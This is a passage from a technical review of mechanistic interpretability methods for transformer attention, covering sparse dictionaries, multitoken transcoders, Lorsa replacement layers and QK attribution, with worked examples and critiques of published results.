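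At least part of the saving has a simpler explanation. A value vector depends only on the residual stream at its own position, and much of what the residual stream contains at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. If heads in both layers read that a token is a surname, two separate dictionaries need one active feature each, while a joint dictionary needs only one, which alone would halve L0. The result shows that the two layers have similar information available to move, but not that they move it together, since the experiment didn't use the attention patterns.

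How the errors are combined may also matter. Jermyn and colleagues added the two normalized errors and divided by $\sqrt 2$. If each error is a fraction of its layer's variance, and the two layers have equal variance, the errors should be averaged. Dividing by $\sqrt 2$ instead of 2 would then overstate the separate dictionaries' combined error by 41%.

They also used the two-layer dictionary to test whether attention features come in distinct sizes. A head that copies any token needs many directions in its OV circuit, whereas a fixed association between tokens needs only one. They grouped features that drew on the heads in similar proportions. They expected many small groups and a few large ones, but group sizes varied smoothly over a wide range.

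### What the features leave out

Jermyn and colleagues also trained dictionaries on attention outputs and added the resulting features to attribution graphs. These graphs show which features are active on one prompt and how much each contributes to the others. Their existing graphs used features that predict MLP layer outputs, and each connection between two features summed every possible route through the attention heads between them. Adding attention features shows the layer and position at which the information moved.

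This made the graphs moderately easier to interpret, but less so than the researchers had expected. The attention features often resembled features already in the graph, or ones a reader could have guessed from it.

They name three limitations. The heads that contribute to a feature vary from prompt to prompt. A feature is active only at the position that receives the information, so its examples do not directly show which tokens the information came from. Attribution by source position partly makes up for this, but only for one text at a time. The most serious limitation is that the method does not explain why the heads attended where they did, because both attributions take the attention pattern as given. On a multiple-choice question, the feature may show that the model is copying option B, but not how the model chose B.

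Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to fill this gap with rules. They trained a dictionary for each head of GPT-2 small and used existing dictionaries to describe the layer's input. For each output feature, they looked for pairs of input features, one on the attended token and one on the current token, that attract attention and activate the output feature. For example, one first-layer feature activates when "then" follows an earlier "If." About 100 such rules described most features well, although less accurately in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it only required distinguishing the 100 examples that activated a feature most strongly from 100 that didn't activate it at all.

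Some features also depended on what was missing from the text. One was active at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" appeared, because "twitter" drew attention away from the token that normally activated the feature. Someone who read only the feature's top examples could easily miss this exception. To rank the rules, Friedman and colleagues assumed that the input features that attract a head's attention are also the ones whose content it moves. They point out that this assumption can fail, for instance when a head attends to the previous token, whatever it is, and copies its meaning.

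### Dead features

Dictionaries on attention outputs tend to waste much of their capacity. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link this to the geometry of the outputs. They measured how many dimensions a set of activations effectively uses. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the centred activations (their spread along perpendicular directions), then

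$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

The effective rank is 2 for two equal singular values and about 1.4 if their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of their dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the loss, compared with 95.3% for the MLP output. Much of the compression happens in the output matrix, so the joined vectors that Kissane and colleagues used should be less compressed.

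The next table gives the share of features that never activated on 10 million tokens, in dictionaries of 32,768 features for Llama-3.1-8B. The full space has 4,096 dimensions.

| Activations | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
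| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs clearly do worse, but effective rank can't be the only cause. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same rank, yet at an L0 of 32, 45.7% of features are dead for layer 15 and only 0.3% for layer 23. Wang, Ge and colleagues say they have found a correlation but not yet a mechanism.

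To reduce the number of dead features, Wang, Ge and colleagues found the directions along which the activations vary most and projected the dictionary's random starting features onto them. In layer 15, with 50 features active at a time, this cut the number of dead features from about 16,000 to 4 and the normalized error from 0.334 to 0.317. With a million features, this initialization and a change of optimizer together cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. The method produced more usable features, though in a blind rating, features from the two methods were about equally easy to interpret.

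They suggest that attention outputs have few effective dimensions because the heads write to overlapping subspaces, and they connect this to attention superposition. But heads can write in the same directions while doing unrelated things at different positions, so overlap alone is weak evidence that the heads share computations.

### When a feature draws on several heads

The "Which" feature in the worked example has a real counterpart in GELU-2L. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in its activation, and they mostly move information from earlier "Which" tokens. The feature raises the logit of the question mark. Kissane and colleagues take the feature as a sign that dictionaries could help with attention superposition.

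A feature that spans heads may also be a by-product of joint training. Suppose two heads each write a vector of length 1 at the same positions, for unrelated reasons. A dictionary can use two features, each with an activation of 1, incurring a penalty of $2\lambda$. Or it can use one feature that points equally into both heads' segments, with an activation of $\sqrt 2$, and the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. Both versions reconstruct $z_i$ perfectly, so training favours the single feature. A feature that spans heads therefore shows that their outputs tend to occur together, which would also happen if the heads were redundant or merely correlated.

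The three heads may do slightly different things. An earlier, informal report on this feature describes a text with two occurrences of "Which", where one head attended mostly to the second and another attended about equally to both. In a text with only one "Which", this difference would not appear.

Comparing heads with random groups of dimensions helps to judge how widely a feature is spread. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) does this in a vision transformer. For each image, it adds up the activations within each of 12 heads, as well as their contributions to the output, and measures how unevenly the totals are distributed across the heads. It then does the same for 12 random groups of dimensions. The totals were only slightly more uneven across the real heads than across the random groups, and the difference was well within the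 variation between images. In that model, grouping dimensions by head reveals very little specialization.

In GELU-2L, by contrast, 586 induction features reached a score of 0.6 for L1H6. A direction spread evenly over the layer's eight heads would give each head a score of only 0.125, so at least some functions in language models are much more concentrated in one head than chance would predict.

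Training one dictionary per head, as Friedman and colleagues did, doesn't settle the question either, because it rules out features shared between heads from the start. A better test of the "Which" feature would be to remove its heads one at a time and then together, measuring the logit of the question mark each time. This would distinguish redundancy from distributed computation. Another option is to give every feature a fixed mix of heads during training, as multitoken transcoders do, and measure how much worse the features become when each is limited to one head.

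## Replacement layers with many small heads

A dictionary trained on attention outputs describes what a layer writes at one position, but it doesn't explain the attention patterns. Some researchers therefore train a replacement module to predict the layer's output from its input. They build the module from many simple parts, which they can interpret instead of the heads. If several heads share a function, a single part may be able to perform it.

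Researchers at Anthropic tried two designs, a wide attention replacement layer and the multitoken transcoder. A group in Shanghai built another, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). All three take the same residual stream input as the original layer.

| | Attention replacement layer | Multitoken transcoder | Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | a head | a feature | a head |
| Its attention pattern | learned | learned mix of the original heads' patterns | learned, shared with a group of other heads |
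| What it can move | any number of dimensions, at a price | one dimension | one dimension |
| What keeps the description simple | penalty on the QK and OV matrices | penalty on feature activations | only the strongest heads count at each token |
| What comes out | attention output | attention output, or the residual stream after the layer | attention output |

### A penalty on complicated heads

Jermyn and colleagues began with the most direct approach. They trained an attention layer with many heads to reproduce the outputs of a layer in an existing model, and added a penalty for every head:

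$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A matrix that uses $r$ dimensions with strength 1 each has a nuclear norm of $r$. The penalty therefore grows with both the number of dimensions a head uses to choose positions and the number of dimensions it moves between them.

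Because of the limits on $\beta$, the penalty splits some heads and keeps others whole. If $\beta = 3/4$ and a layer has four unrelated skip-trigrams, each needing one dimension in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit, a single head that handles all four has a penalty of $(4 \times 4)^{3/4} = 8$. Four separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, a total of 4, so training favours separate heads.

An induction function that can match any of four preceding tokens and copy any of four following ones also has a penalty of 8 in one head. Splitting it into heads with one dimension per circuit would take a head for each of the 16 combinations, for a total penalty of 16, so training keeps the function in one head. In general, $N$ skip-trigrams have a penalty of $N^{2\beta}$ in one head and $N$ in separate heads, so $\beta$ must exceed 1/2 for training to split them. Induction with $N$ matches and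 $M$ copied tokens has a penalty of $(NM)^\beta$ in one head and $NM$ in separate heads, so $\beta$ must stay below 1 for training to keep it whole. (Jermyn and colleagues expect this second result if the QK and OV circuits act in mostly separate subspaces.) By the same arithmetic, training would split the line-width head, whose behaviours use separate dimensions, and keep a broad induction head whole.

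Computing nuclear norms at every training step takes a lot of compute. Penalizing the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ has the same effect and takes little. Many pairs $W_Q$ and $W_K$ give the same $W_{QK}$, and the smallest possible value of half their summed squared entries is the nuclear norm of $W_{QK}$. Training can reach the pair with this smallest value because changing the pair need not change $W_{QK}$.

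Some heads in the new layer implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results remained messy. Jermyn and colleagues think the most likely cause was poorly tuned training. They found it hard to run large numbers of heads efficiently, and they had to choose among many loss functions and settings without a clear way to compare them. Reconstruction error wasn't enough, because a layer with complicated heads may also have a low error. They think the approach could probably work, though not easily, and have turned to simpler experiments that each address part of the problem.

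### Moving features with mixed attention patterns

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input through a large set of sparse features. Ordinary transcoders treat each position separately, so they can imitate an MLP layer but not attention. The multitoken transcoder of Jermyn and colleagues adds a step that moves features between positions:

1. At every position $j$, an encoder computes how active each feature is: $f_m(j) = \text{ReLU}(w_m \cdot x_j + b_m)$.
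2. Each feature has a learned head loading vector, with one number $c_{mh}$ for every original head and one number $c_{m0}$ for staying in place. These numbers mix the original attention patterns into a pattern for that feature: $P^m_{ij} = \sum_h c_{mh} A^h_{ij}$, plus $c_{m0}$ when $i = j$.
3. This pattern moves the activations to their destinations: $g_m(i) = \sum_j P^m_{ij} f_m(j)$.
4. A decoder adds $g_m(i)\, d_m$ to the predicted output at position $i$.

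Loadings can be negative, so a feature can subtract part of one head's attention pattern from another's. This lets the feature read from only one of two tokens, even though both heads attend to both tokens. Effective attention uses the same calculation, except that here the loadings have to be learned in training. Anthropic's toy model of attention superposition also mixes patterns this way.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the point where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Another tracked passages in which a negation overturns a negative sentiment, and its output changed sign where the sentiment changed. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often had nearly identical loadings. Other groups of features with similar loadings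 dealt with position in a sentence, delimiters, or induction in code.

Many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what this achieves, but suggest that the features might detect changes between neighbouring tokens, much as an edge detector does in an image.

When trained to predict the residual stream after the whole layer, including its MLP, the transcoder learned many features that used only information from their own token position. It learned far fewer when trained to predict only the attention output. It still learned some, so heads apparently do a little computation that doesn't move information between positions.

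A multitoken transcoder shows both where a feature's information starts and where it ends up, unlike a dictionary on attention outputs. But its attention patterns still come from the original heads, so it can't explain why those heads attended where they did.

### Binding each feature to one head

If heads correspond to attention units, a transcoder shouldn't need to combine several heads in one feature. Jermyn and colleagues tested this by training a version that kept only the largest entry of each loading vector, so that a single head moved each feature. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, and more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. Jermyn and colleagues took these results as moderate support for attention superposition.

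With enough features, the single-head version can still reproduce any attention layer, because a layer is a sum over its heads and the features can describe what each head moves separately. The restriction only makes the description longer, and either redundancy or superposition can cause that.

Suppose two induction heads each copy the name they attend to, and each would write the same vector $v$ if it attended fully. In one text their attention weights on the name are 0.8 and 0.6, so together they write $1.4v$. In another the weights are 0.2 and 0.9, so they write $1.1v$. One feature with a loading of 1 on both heads reproduces both outputs. A feature bound to the first head could match the first output if it wrote $1.75v$ at full attention, but it would then write only $0.35v$ in the second text. If each feature is bound to a single head, the replacement layer needs two features here,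 which doubles L0, even though each head can copy the name by itself and nothing is in superposition.

The mixed version can set all but one loading to zero, so with good training it can't do worse than the single-head version. Only the size of the gap between them is informative, and some of that gap may come from the way a hard choice of one head affects training. If only the chosen head's loading receives a gradient, a feature that starts with the wrong head may have trouble switching. One could measure these effects by training both versions on an artificial layer with hand-set heads, first with separate functions and then with duplicates.

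The comparison also depends on how fit is measured. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of MLP layers, distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a module reproduces a layer's output) from replacement (how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's after the module is swapped in). Transcoders fell between two neuron-based variants on reconstruction error but changed the predictions substantially more than any neuron-based variant did. Jermyn and colleagues compared their two versions on reconstruction error, so mixed features could reproduce the attention output more efficiently without being a better replacement for it. Wang and colleagues, whose group also developed Lorsa, point out that the success of sparse dictionary methods isn't a direct test of superposition.

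The stronger conclusion is that features that can combine heads describe an attention layer's output more concisely than features limited to one head each, whether the heads duplicate each other or share a computation.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

A multitoken transcoder jointly learns what to move and how to move it. The model may instead have general-purpose features in the residual stream, with each head moving whichever of them it reads. If so, features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, moved by the heads, should describe attention as well as a multitoken transcoder does.

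Jermyn and colleagues first compared transcoder features with sparse autoencoder features on the same texts. For each text, they moved each autoencoder feature through only the head that moved it most. Using a single head favours the transcoder, though choosing that head separately for each text favours the autoencoder. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, which they regard as weak evidence that the QK and OV conditions belong together.

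They then trained an encoder only to support a sparse autoencoder, and gave its features to a separate decoder that moved each through a single head. The decoder couldn't influence which features the encoder learned. Many of the resulting features attended broadly or served several purposes, and they were much harder to interpret than those of the ordinary single-head transcoder. The combined model did somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was high, and otherwise did about as well or substantially worse.

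These results favour learning the two together, but another explanation is possible. A sparse autoencoder must reconstruct everything in its input, including information that no head in this layer moves, while the transcoder can devote all its features to what the layer uses. Training the autoencoder on the heads' value vectors, which already exclude most of what the heads don't use, could separate the two explanations.

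### No preferred number of dimensions

Neither the two-layer dictionary on value vectors nor the multitoken transcoders showed a sharp divide between narrow attention units, which move one dimension, and broad ones, which move many. Each transcoder feature moves one dimension, so a broad unit should appear as a group of features that share an attention pattern but move different dimensions.

Jermyn and colleagues used k-means to cluster features by their head loadings, trying a wide range of cluster counts. Cluster sizes followed a smooth power law. This suggests a continuum of induction units, from those that copy large parts of the residual stream to those that copy smaller parts.

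Group size is an imperfect measure of dimension, because two unrelated features that use the same head in the same way have the same loading. In the line-width head, for example, a feature for years and one for line breaks could end up in one group, although they belong to different behaviours. The smooth distribution is evidence against two sharply separate kinds of unit, but it doesn't show the dimension of any particular unit. As a next step, Jermyn and colleagues suggest transcoders whose features move different numbers of dimensions.

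### How Lorsa works

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, returned to a wide layer that learns its own attention patterns. They avoided the penalty on matrices by fixing the size of each head's output in advance. A Lorsa head has the usual queries and keys, but its value is a single number, and it writes along a single direction:

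$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, (w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output at } i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^h_i\, w_o^h$$

At each position, the replacement layer keeps only the $K$ heads with the largest activations $z^h_i$. Training minimizes the squared error between its output and that of the original layer. The terms in the sum for $z^h_i$ show how much each earlier token contributed, and because each Lorsa head has only one attention pattern, we don't need to add up contributions from several heads.

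He and colleagues trained Lorsa layers for two models on samples from 800 million tokens of text:

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Width of queries and keys | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original → Lorsa | 2.25M → 18M | 64M → 512M |

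A Lorsa layer has thousands of heads but far fewer attention patterns, because many heads share a QK set. Every 64 heads share one set in Pythia-160M, and every 128 do in Llama. The layer therefore has only eight times as many attention patterns as the original, although it has about 500 or 1,000 times as many heads. The heads that share a set act almost like one ordinary attention head in which only the strongest output dimensions count. He et al. still treat them as separate heads because they often have related but distinct functions, though some groups have no clear common theme.

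He et al. would have preferred small QK circuits too, but performance dropped sharply when they made queries and keys narrower than in the original heads, or used fewer QK sets than the layer had heads. Narrow QK circuits may be hard to train, or an attention unit may need many dimensions to determine where it attends. An induction unit, for example, has to recognize a match for many different preceding tokens.

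One of their checks amounts to another single-head test. They gave Lorsa the original heads' QK weights and kept these fixed, so every Lorsa head had to use the pattern of one original head. Lorsa then failed to explain 12.4% of the output's variance, compared with 11.3% when it learned the QK weights from scratch. The original patterns are therefore somewhat worse, but they account for most of what Lorsa can reproduce. This increase in error isn't directly comparable with the factor of two to four in L0, the number of active features, even though it looks much smaller, because a small change in error can require many more features.

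### What the Lorsa heads do

In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found narrower versions of many known heads. There are separate Lorsa heads for induction on last names, induction in Italian, abbreviations in parentheses and the word "you". Others handle succession, copy suppression or attention sinks. The successor head in Pythia-1.4B handled both acronyms and succession, while Lorsa has a separate head for each. But the two Lorsa heads shown as examples are in different layers of a smaller model, so they don't show that Lorsa split one head that had both functions.

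In Llama-3.1-8B, some Lorsa heads attend from every later word in a passage to keywords about one topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. He et al. suggest that these heads keep the topic available and steer predictions towards words that fit it.

Their most detailed example is the prompt "36+62=" in the same model. Six Lorsa heads bring information about the two numbers to the final position:

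| Number | Lorsa head's condition | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| First | from 27 to 43 | 17 numbers |
| First | last digit 4, 5 or 6 | 34, 35, 36 |
| First | last digit 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| Second | from 55 to 99 | 45 numbers |
| Second | from 38 to 63 | 55 to 63 |
| Second | last digit 2 | 62 |

Three overlapping conditions identify each of the numbers 36 and 62, and no single head represents either one. The heads for the second number are in layer 15, and those for the first are in layer 16. These heads fetch the numbers but don't add them, so other components have to compute the sum, 98.

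If the description is right, removing the head for last digits 6, 7 and 8 should make the model confuse 36 with 34 and 35, and removing the head for 27 to 43 should make it confuse 36 with numbers such as 26 and 46. In practice, the conditions are probably less sharp than those in the table. If a head also responds weakly to numbers just outside its range, the other heads would have to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

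The labels also depend on the type of problem. The head for a last digit of 2 responds in additions when the second number ends in 2, but in subtractions when the smaller number ends in 2. In multiplications it responds when the second number is 2 or 12, and in divisions only when that number is 2. A broader label, such as "the relevant number involves a 2", covers most of this but gives less specific predictions. Fetching one number takes three Lorsa heads, so a single head can perform only part of a function that a reader would name and still respond under more than one condition.

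### Tracing Lorsa heads to the original heads

To find out how many original heads correspond to a Lorsa head, He and colleagues expressed its output vector as a combination of the original heads' output vectors, using more than a million tokens. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of the Lorsa head's output.

The main text of the Lorsa paper says that about 25% of Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M are spread over several original heads, but a fuller count in the appendix gives about half. In that count, roughly 50% of Lorsa heads come mainly from one original head, 25% from two, 12.5% from three and 12.5% from more than three. The main text's figure would fit a count of only the Lorsa heads that come mainly from three or more original heads. The proportions didn't change systematically from layer to layer.

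The 90% threshold is strict enough that a Lorsa head that gets 85% of its output from one original head and 15% from another counts as spread over two. More importantly, the method compares output vectors, so it splits the attribution between original heads that write the same thing. The Lorsa head for "you" draws almost equally on L5H0 and L5H7, both induction heads. Each may be able to copy "you" without the other, but only an ablation could show this.

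He et al. also cite the survey of GPT-2 small as evidence for attention superposition, but they misread it as leaving more than 90% of the heads uninterpreted. The survey is evidence that heads are polysemantic, but not that functions are spread across heads.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

He et al. compared how well a language model could explain Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features. GPT-4o wrote a description of each head or feature from eight texts that activated it strongly, then used the description to predict activations on four more such texts and four random ones. In a second test, it predicted how much each earlier token contributed to the activation.

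With 12 layers and two tests, this made 24 comparisons, each based on 100 Lorsa heads and 100 features. Lorsa scored significantly better in six and significantly worse in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant difference, so some of these nine are probably real, but they don't all favor the same method. The two methods are about equally interpretable by this measure, and both scored lower in deeper layers.

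Lorsa generally reproduces the attention output less accurately than a sparse autoencoder, but its task is harder because it has to predict that output from the layer's input, while an autoencoder receives the output itself. The two methods tend to make larger errors on the same tokens, which suggests that both miss something in the output, such as very rare features or information that isn't sparse.

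Most Lorsa heads were inactive despite a search for better training settings, so the number of useful heads per layer is well below 6,000 or 32,000. Wang and colleagues later applied their sparse autoencoder initialization to replacement layers, where it also reduced the number of dead units.

### Replacing attention and MLPs together

Replacement layers could eventually let researchers trace a whole computation through readable parts. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's earlier method for building attribution graphs, replaces the MLP layers with transcoders but keeps the original attention. He and colleagues replaced both in a two-layer model and could follow the induction circuit from one layer to the next, but the model was too limited to show much else. In their main experiments, early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers through queries and keys failed.

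A peer-reviewed version of the paper by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) adds "subtoken induction heads", which work on characters rather than whole tokens.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Anyone can generate graphs from these "Complete Replacement Models" on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. Each Lorsa layer has about 16,000 heads, of which 64 are active per token. For each Lorsa head in a graph, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the query and key features that contribute most to the head's attention, which multitoken transcoders can't provide.

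Such a graph describes the replacement, so its value as an explanation depends on whether the original model works the same way. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* sets the standard that a change to the replacement should have the same effect as the corresponding change to the original. Researchers can easily match the removal of a Lorsa head's output by subtracting the same vector from the original attention output. A change to where the head attends is harder to match if its output comes from three original heads with different attention patterns, because no single pattern in the original model corresponds to the Lorsa head's.

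## Explaining where a head attends

Multitoken transcoders and dictionaries trained on attention outputs both take the heads' attention patterns as given. Jermyn and colleagues think the main open problem in understanding attention is how attention patterns form.

An attention score is linear in the residual vector at the query position and, separately, in the one at the key position. If a dictionary breaks both vectors into features, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one from each position.

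### From a score to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues call this method QK attribution. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the residual vector at position $i$ by features with activations $f_a(i)$ and directions $d_a$, plus a bias $b$ and an error $e_i$ that it fails to reconstruct:

$$x_i = \hat x_i + e_i, \qquad \hat x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b$$

Putting this into $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives

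$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_{a,c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c}_{\text{feature pairs}} + \underbrace{\sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_c f_c(j)\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_c + b^\top W_{QK}\, b}_{\text{bias terms}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + \hat x_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{error terms}}$$

The activations change from text to text, but the interaction $d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c$ depends only on the weights and the dictionary. (Most models normalize the residual stream before a head reads it, and Kamath and colleagues treat that step as linear on the given prompt. GPT-2 also adds constant vectors to its queries and keys. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, write out the extra bias terms that result.)

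If we ignore normalization, any of these terms without a key-side feature or error is the same at every key position, so softmax cancels it. The terms that pair the query-side bias with a key feature do affect the attention pattern, because they favour certain tokens whatever the current token is.

For example, suppose two features have activations (2, 1) at the query position and (1, 3) at the key position. Each feature interacts only with itself, with strengths of 1.5 and 0.5. The first feature contributes $2 \times 1 \times 1.5 = 3$ and the second contributes $1 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, so the attention score is 4.5 before bias and error terms.

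The larger term may not explain why the head attends there. If another key position has activations (1, 0), its score is 3, all from the first pair. The two positions' scores differ by 1.5, entirely because of the second pair. If these are the only two positions and we leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the original position gets 82% of the attention.

Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, including negative terms, but someone still has to search them for the relevant comparison. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, instead subtract the average score of all other positions and decompose the difference, which they call relative attention. This removes whatever the positions have in common. But the softmax weight on a position depends mostly on the highest-scoring other positions, and an average over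 a hundred positions can hide one that scored almost as high.

### Finding the heads that matter

A large model has far too many heads to explain one by one, so Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph. Such a graph may show that a "Sally" feature at one token raised the logit of "Sally" at a later token, without showing which heads carried the information. To find out, they split each edge of the graph among the heads. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $p_s$, and a target feature in the next layer at position $p_t$, the head loading is

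$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{p_t p_s}$$

A head has a large loading only if it attends from the target's position to the source's position and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. QK attribution then explains why the heads with large loadings attended there.

This works only for features one layer apart. If two features are five layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or bypass them all at each layer. That makes $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes, not counting the different positions a route can pass through.

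Kamath and colleagues therefore place checkpoints, which are features at every layer that all routes must pass through. They considered multitoken transcoders and autoencoders on attention outputs, but errors from both built up across layers until they dominated the graph. They settled on autoencoders for the residual stream. With these, steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for one prompt. The graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia use Lorsa heads as checkpoints.

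Several heads in a layer can still contribute to the same edge. Draye and colleagues counted how many heads it takes to account for 90% of an edge's attribution. Their sparse version of GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the original and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. These shorter explanations describe the retrained model rather than the original GPT-2.

### What heads match on in Claude 3.5 Haiku

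In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues applied the method to several prompts. The first was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally".

At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends back to "Aunt" and records that the previous token was "Aunt". The main terms in their attention scores pair a query feature for first names with a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". So in this text, heads that act as previous-token heads find the preceding word at least partly by its content. At the second "Aunt", later heads match key features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the match on aunt and uncle names to stop the model from repeating "Sally".

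This explanation leaves out position. If a text contains several names with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but feature pairs alone don't explain how it does. With rotary position embedding, the interaction becomes $d_a^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, d_c$, so how two features interact depends on the distance between their tokens. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without this rotation. They expect it to extend to the common variants but leave the role of position in this example to future work.

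A second prompt ends with "Aunt Mary" after an earlier "Aunt Mary Sue", and the model answers "Sue". The scores had this structure:

| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Query: name of an aunt or uncle | weak | strong |

A head that matched along only one direction couldn't produce this table. Each entry would be the product of one number for the query feature and one for the key feature, so two strong entries on the diagonal would force at least one strong entry off it. The heads must therefore use at least two independent matches. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, partly because the query-side bias also favours names in general. The two matches still serve a single function, because both direct attention to the same token, which the heads then copy.

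The model completes the French sentence *Le contraire de "petit" est* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". A small set of heads turned features for "small" into features for "large". Their attention depended on query features for opposites and key features for adjectives. Suppressing the features for opposites made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it began to predict "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

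Kamath and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. Because of the query-side bias, the relevant heads always attend more to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and this preference is stronger when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues describe the same match in the answer-selection head. Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to option A or C, which changed the model's answer. They couldn't fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" feature seemed to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms hid the contributions of other tokens.

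### Same features, different heads

The clearest case for head loadings came from the question "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". In both graphs, features on "banana" fed into a judgement about the statement. The heads carrying that edge explained why the judgements differed, which the banana features alone did not. Concordance heads carried it when the color was right, and discordance heads carried it when the color was wrong. Pairing a banana feature with a yellow feature raised the attention score in concordance heads and lowered it in discordance heads, and pairing it with a red feature did the opposite.

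Kamath and colleagues then kept "yellow" in the prompt but suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one, only in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head was enough to flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a stronger intervention than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement.

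The same heads also checked sums. For "18+5=23?", a query feature for numbers five apart matched the "5". The model showed no clear sign of first working out the sum and then comparing it with 23.

The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which don't depend on a prompt or a dictionary, tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Roughly, concordance heads attend to vectors that resemble the one at their own position, and discordance heads avoid them. This suggests that the heads check for agreement in general, although two kinds of question aren't enough to show how far this extends.

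### From single prompts to rules

A QK attribution explains one attention score in one text. Since the interactions between features don't depend on the text, a table of them might reveal general rules. In a July 2025 note, Chris Olah of Anthropic explains that in the table for an induction head, the large entries should lie along the diagonal, which pairs each feature with its own "previous token" version.

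Tables from real models are harder to read. An informal post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, computes them for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B from a dictionary of about 16,000 features, which gives more than 250 million feature pairs per head. The QK tables were harder to interpret than the corresponding OV tables, and they did not include the effect of rotary position embedding.

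A large entry may also be irrelevant. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, point out that two features with a strong interaction may never occur together in the right order, or may always be weakly active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) raises the problem of competition again, because a raw score doesn't show whether a key feature would get more attention than the others. It applies softmax across the whole dictionary, as if every feature stood alone at its own position. This makes the entries comparable, but in real text whole tokens compete for attention, each with its own mix of features.

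### Training on the attention pattern

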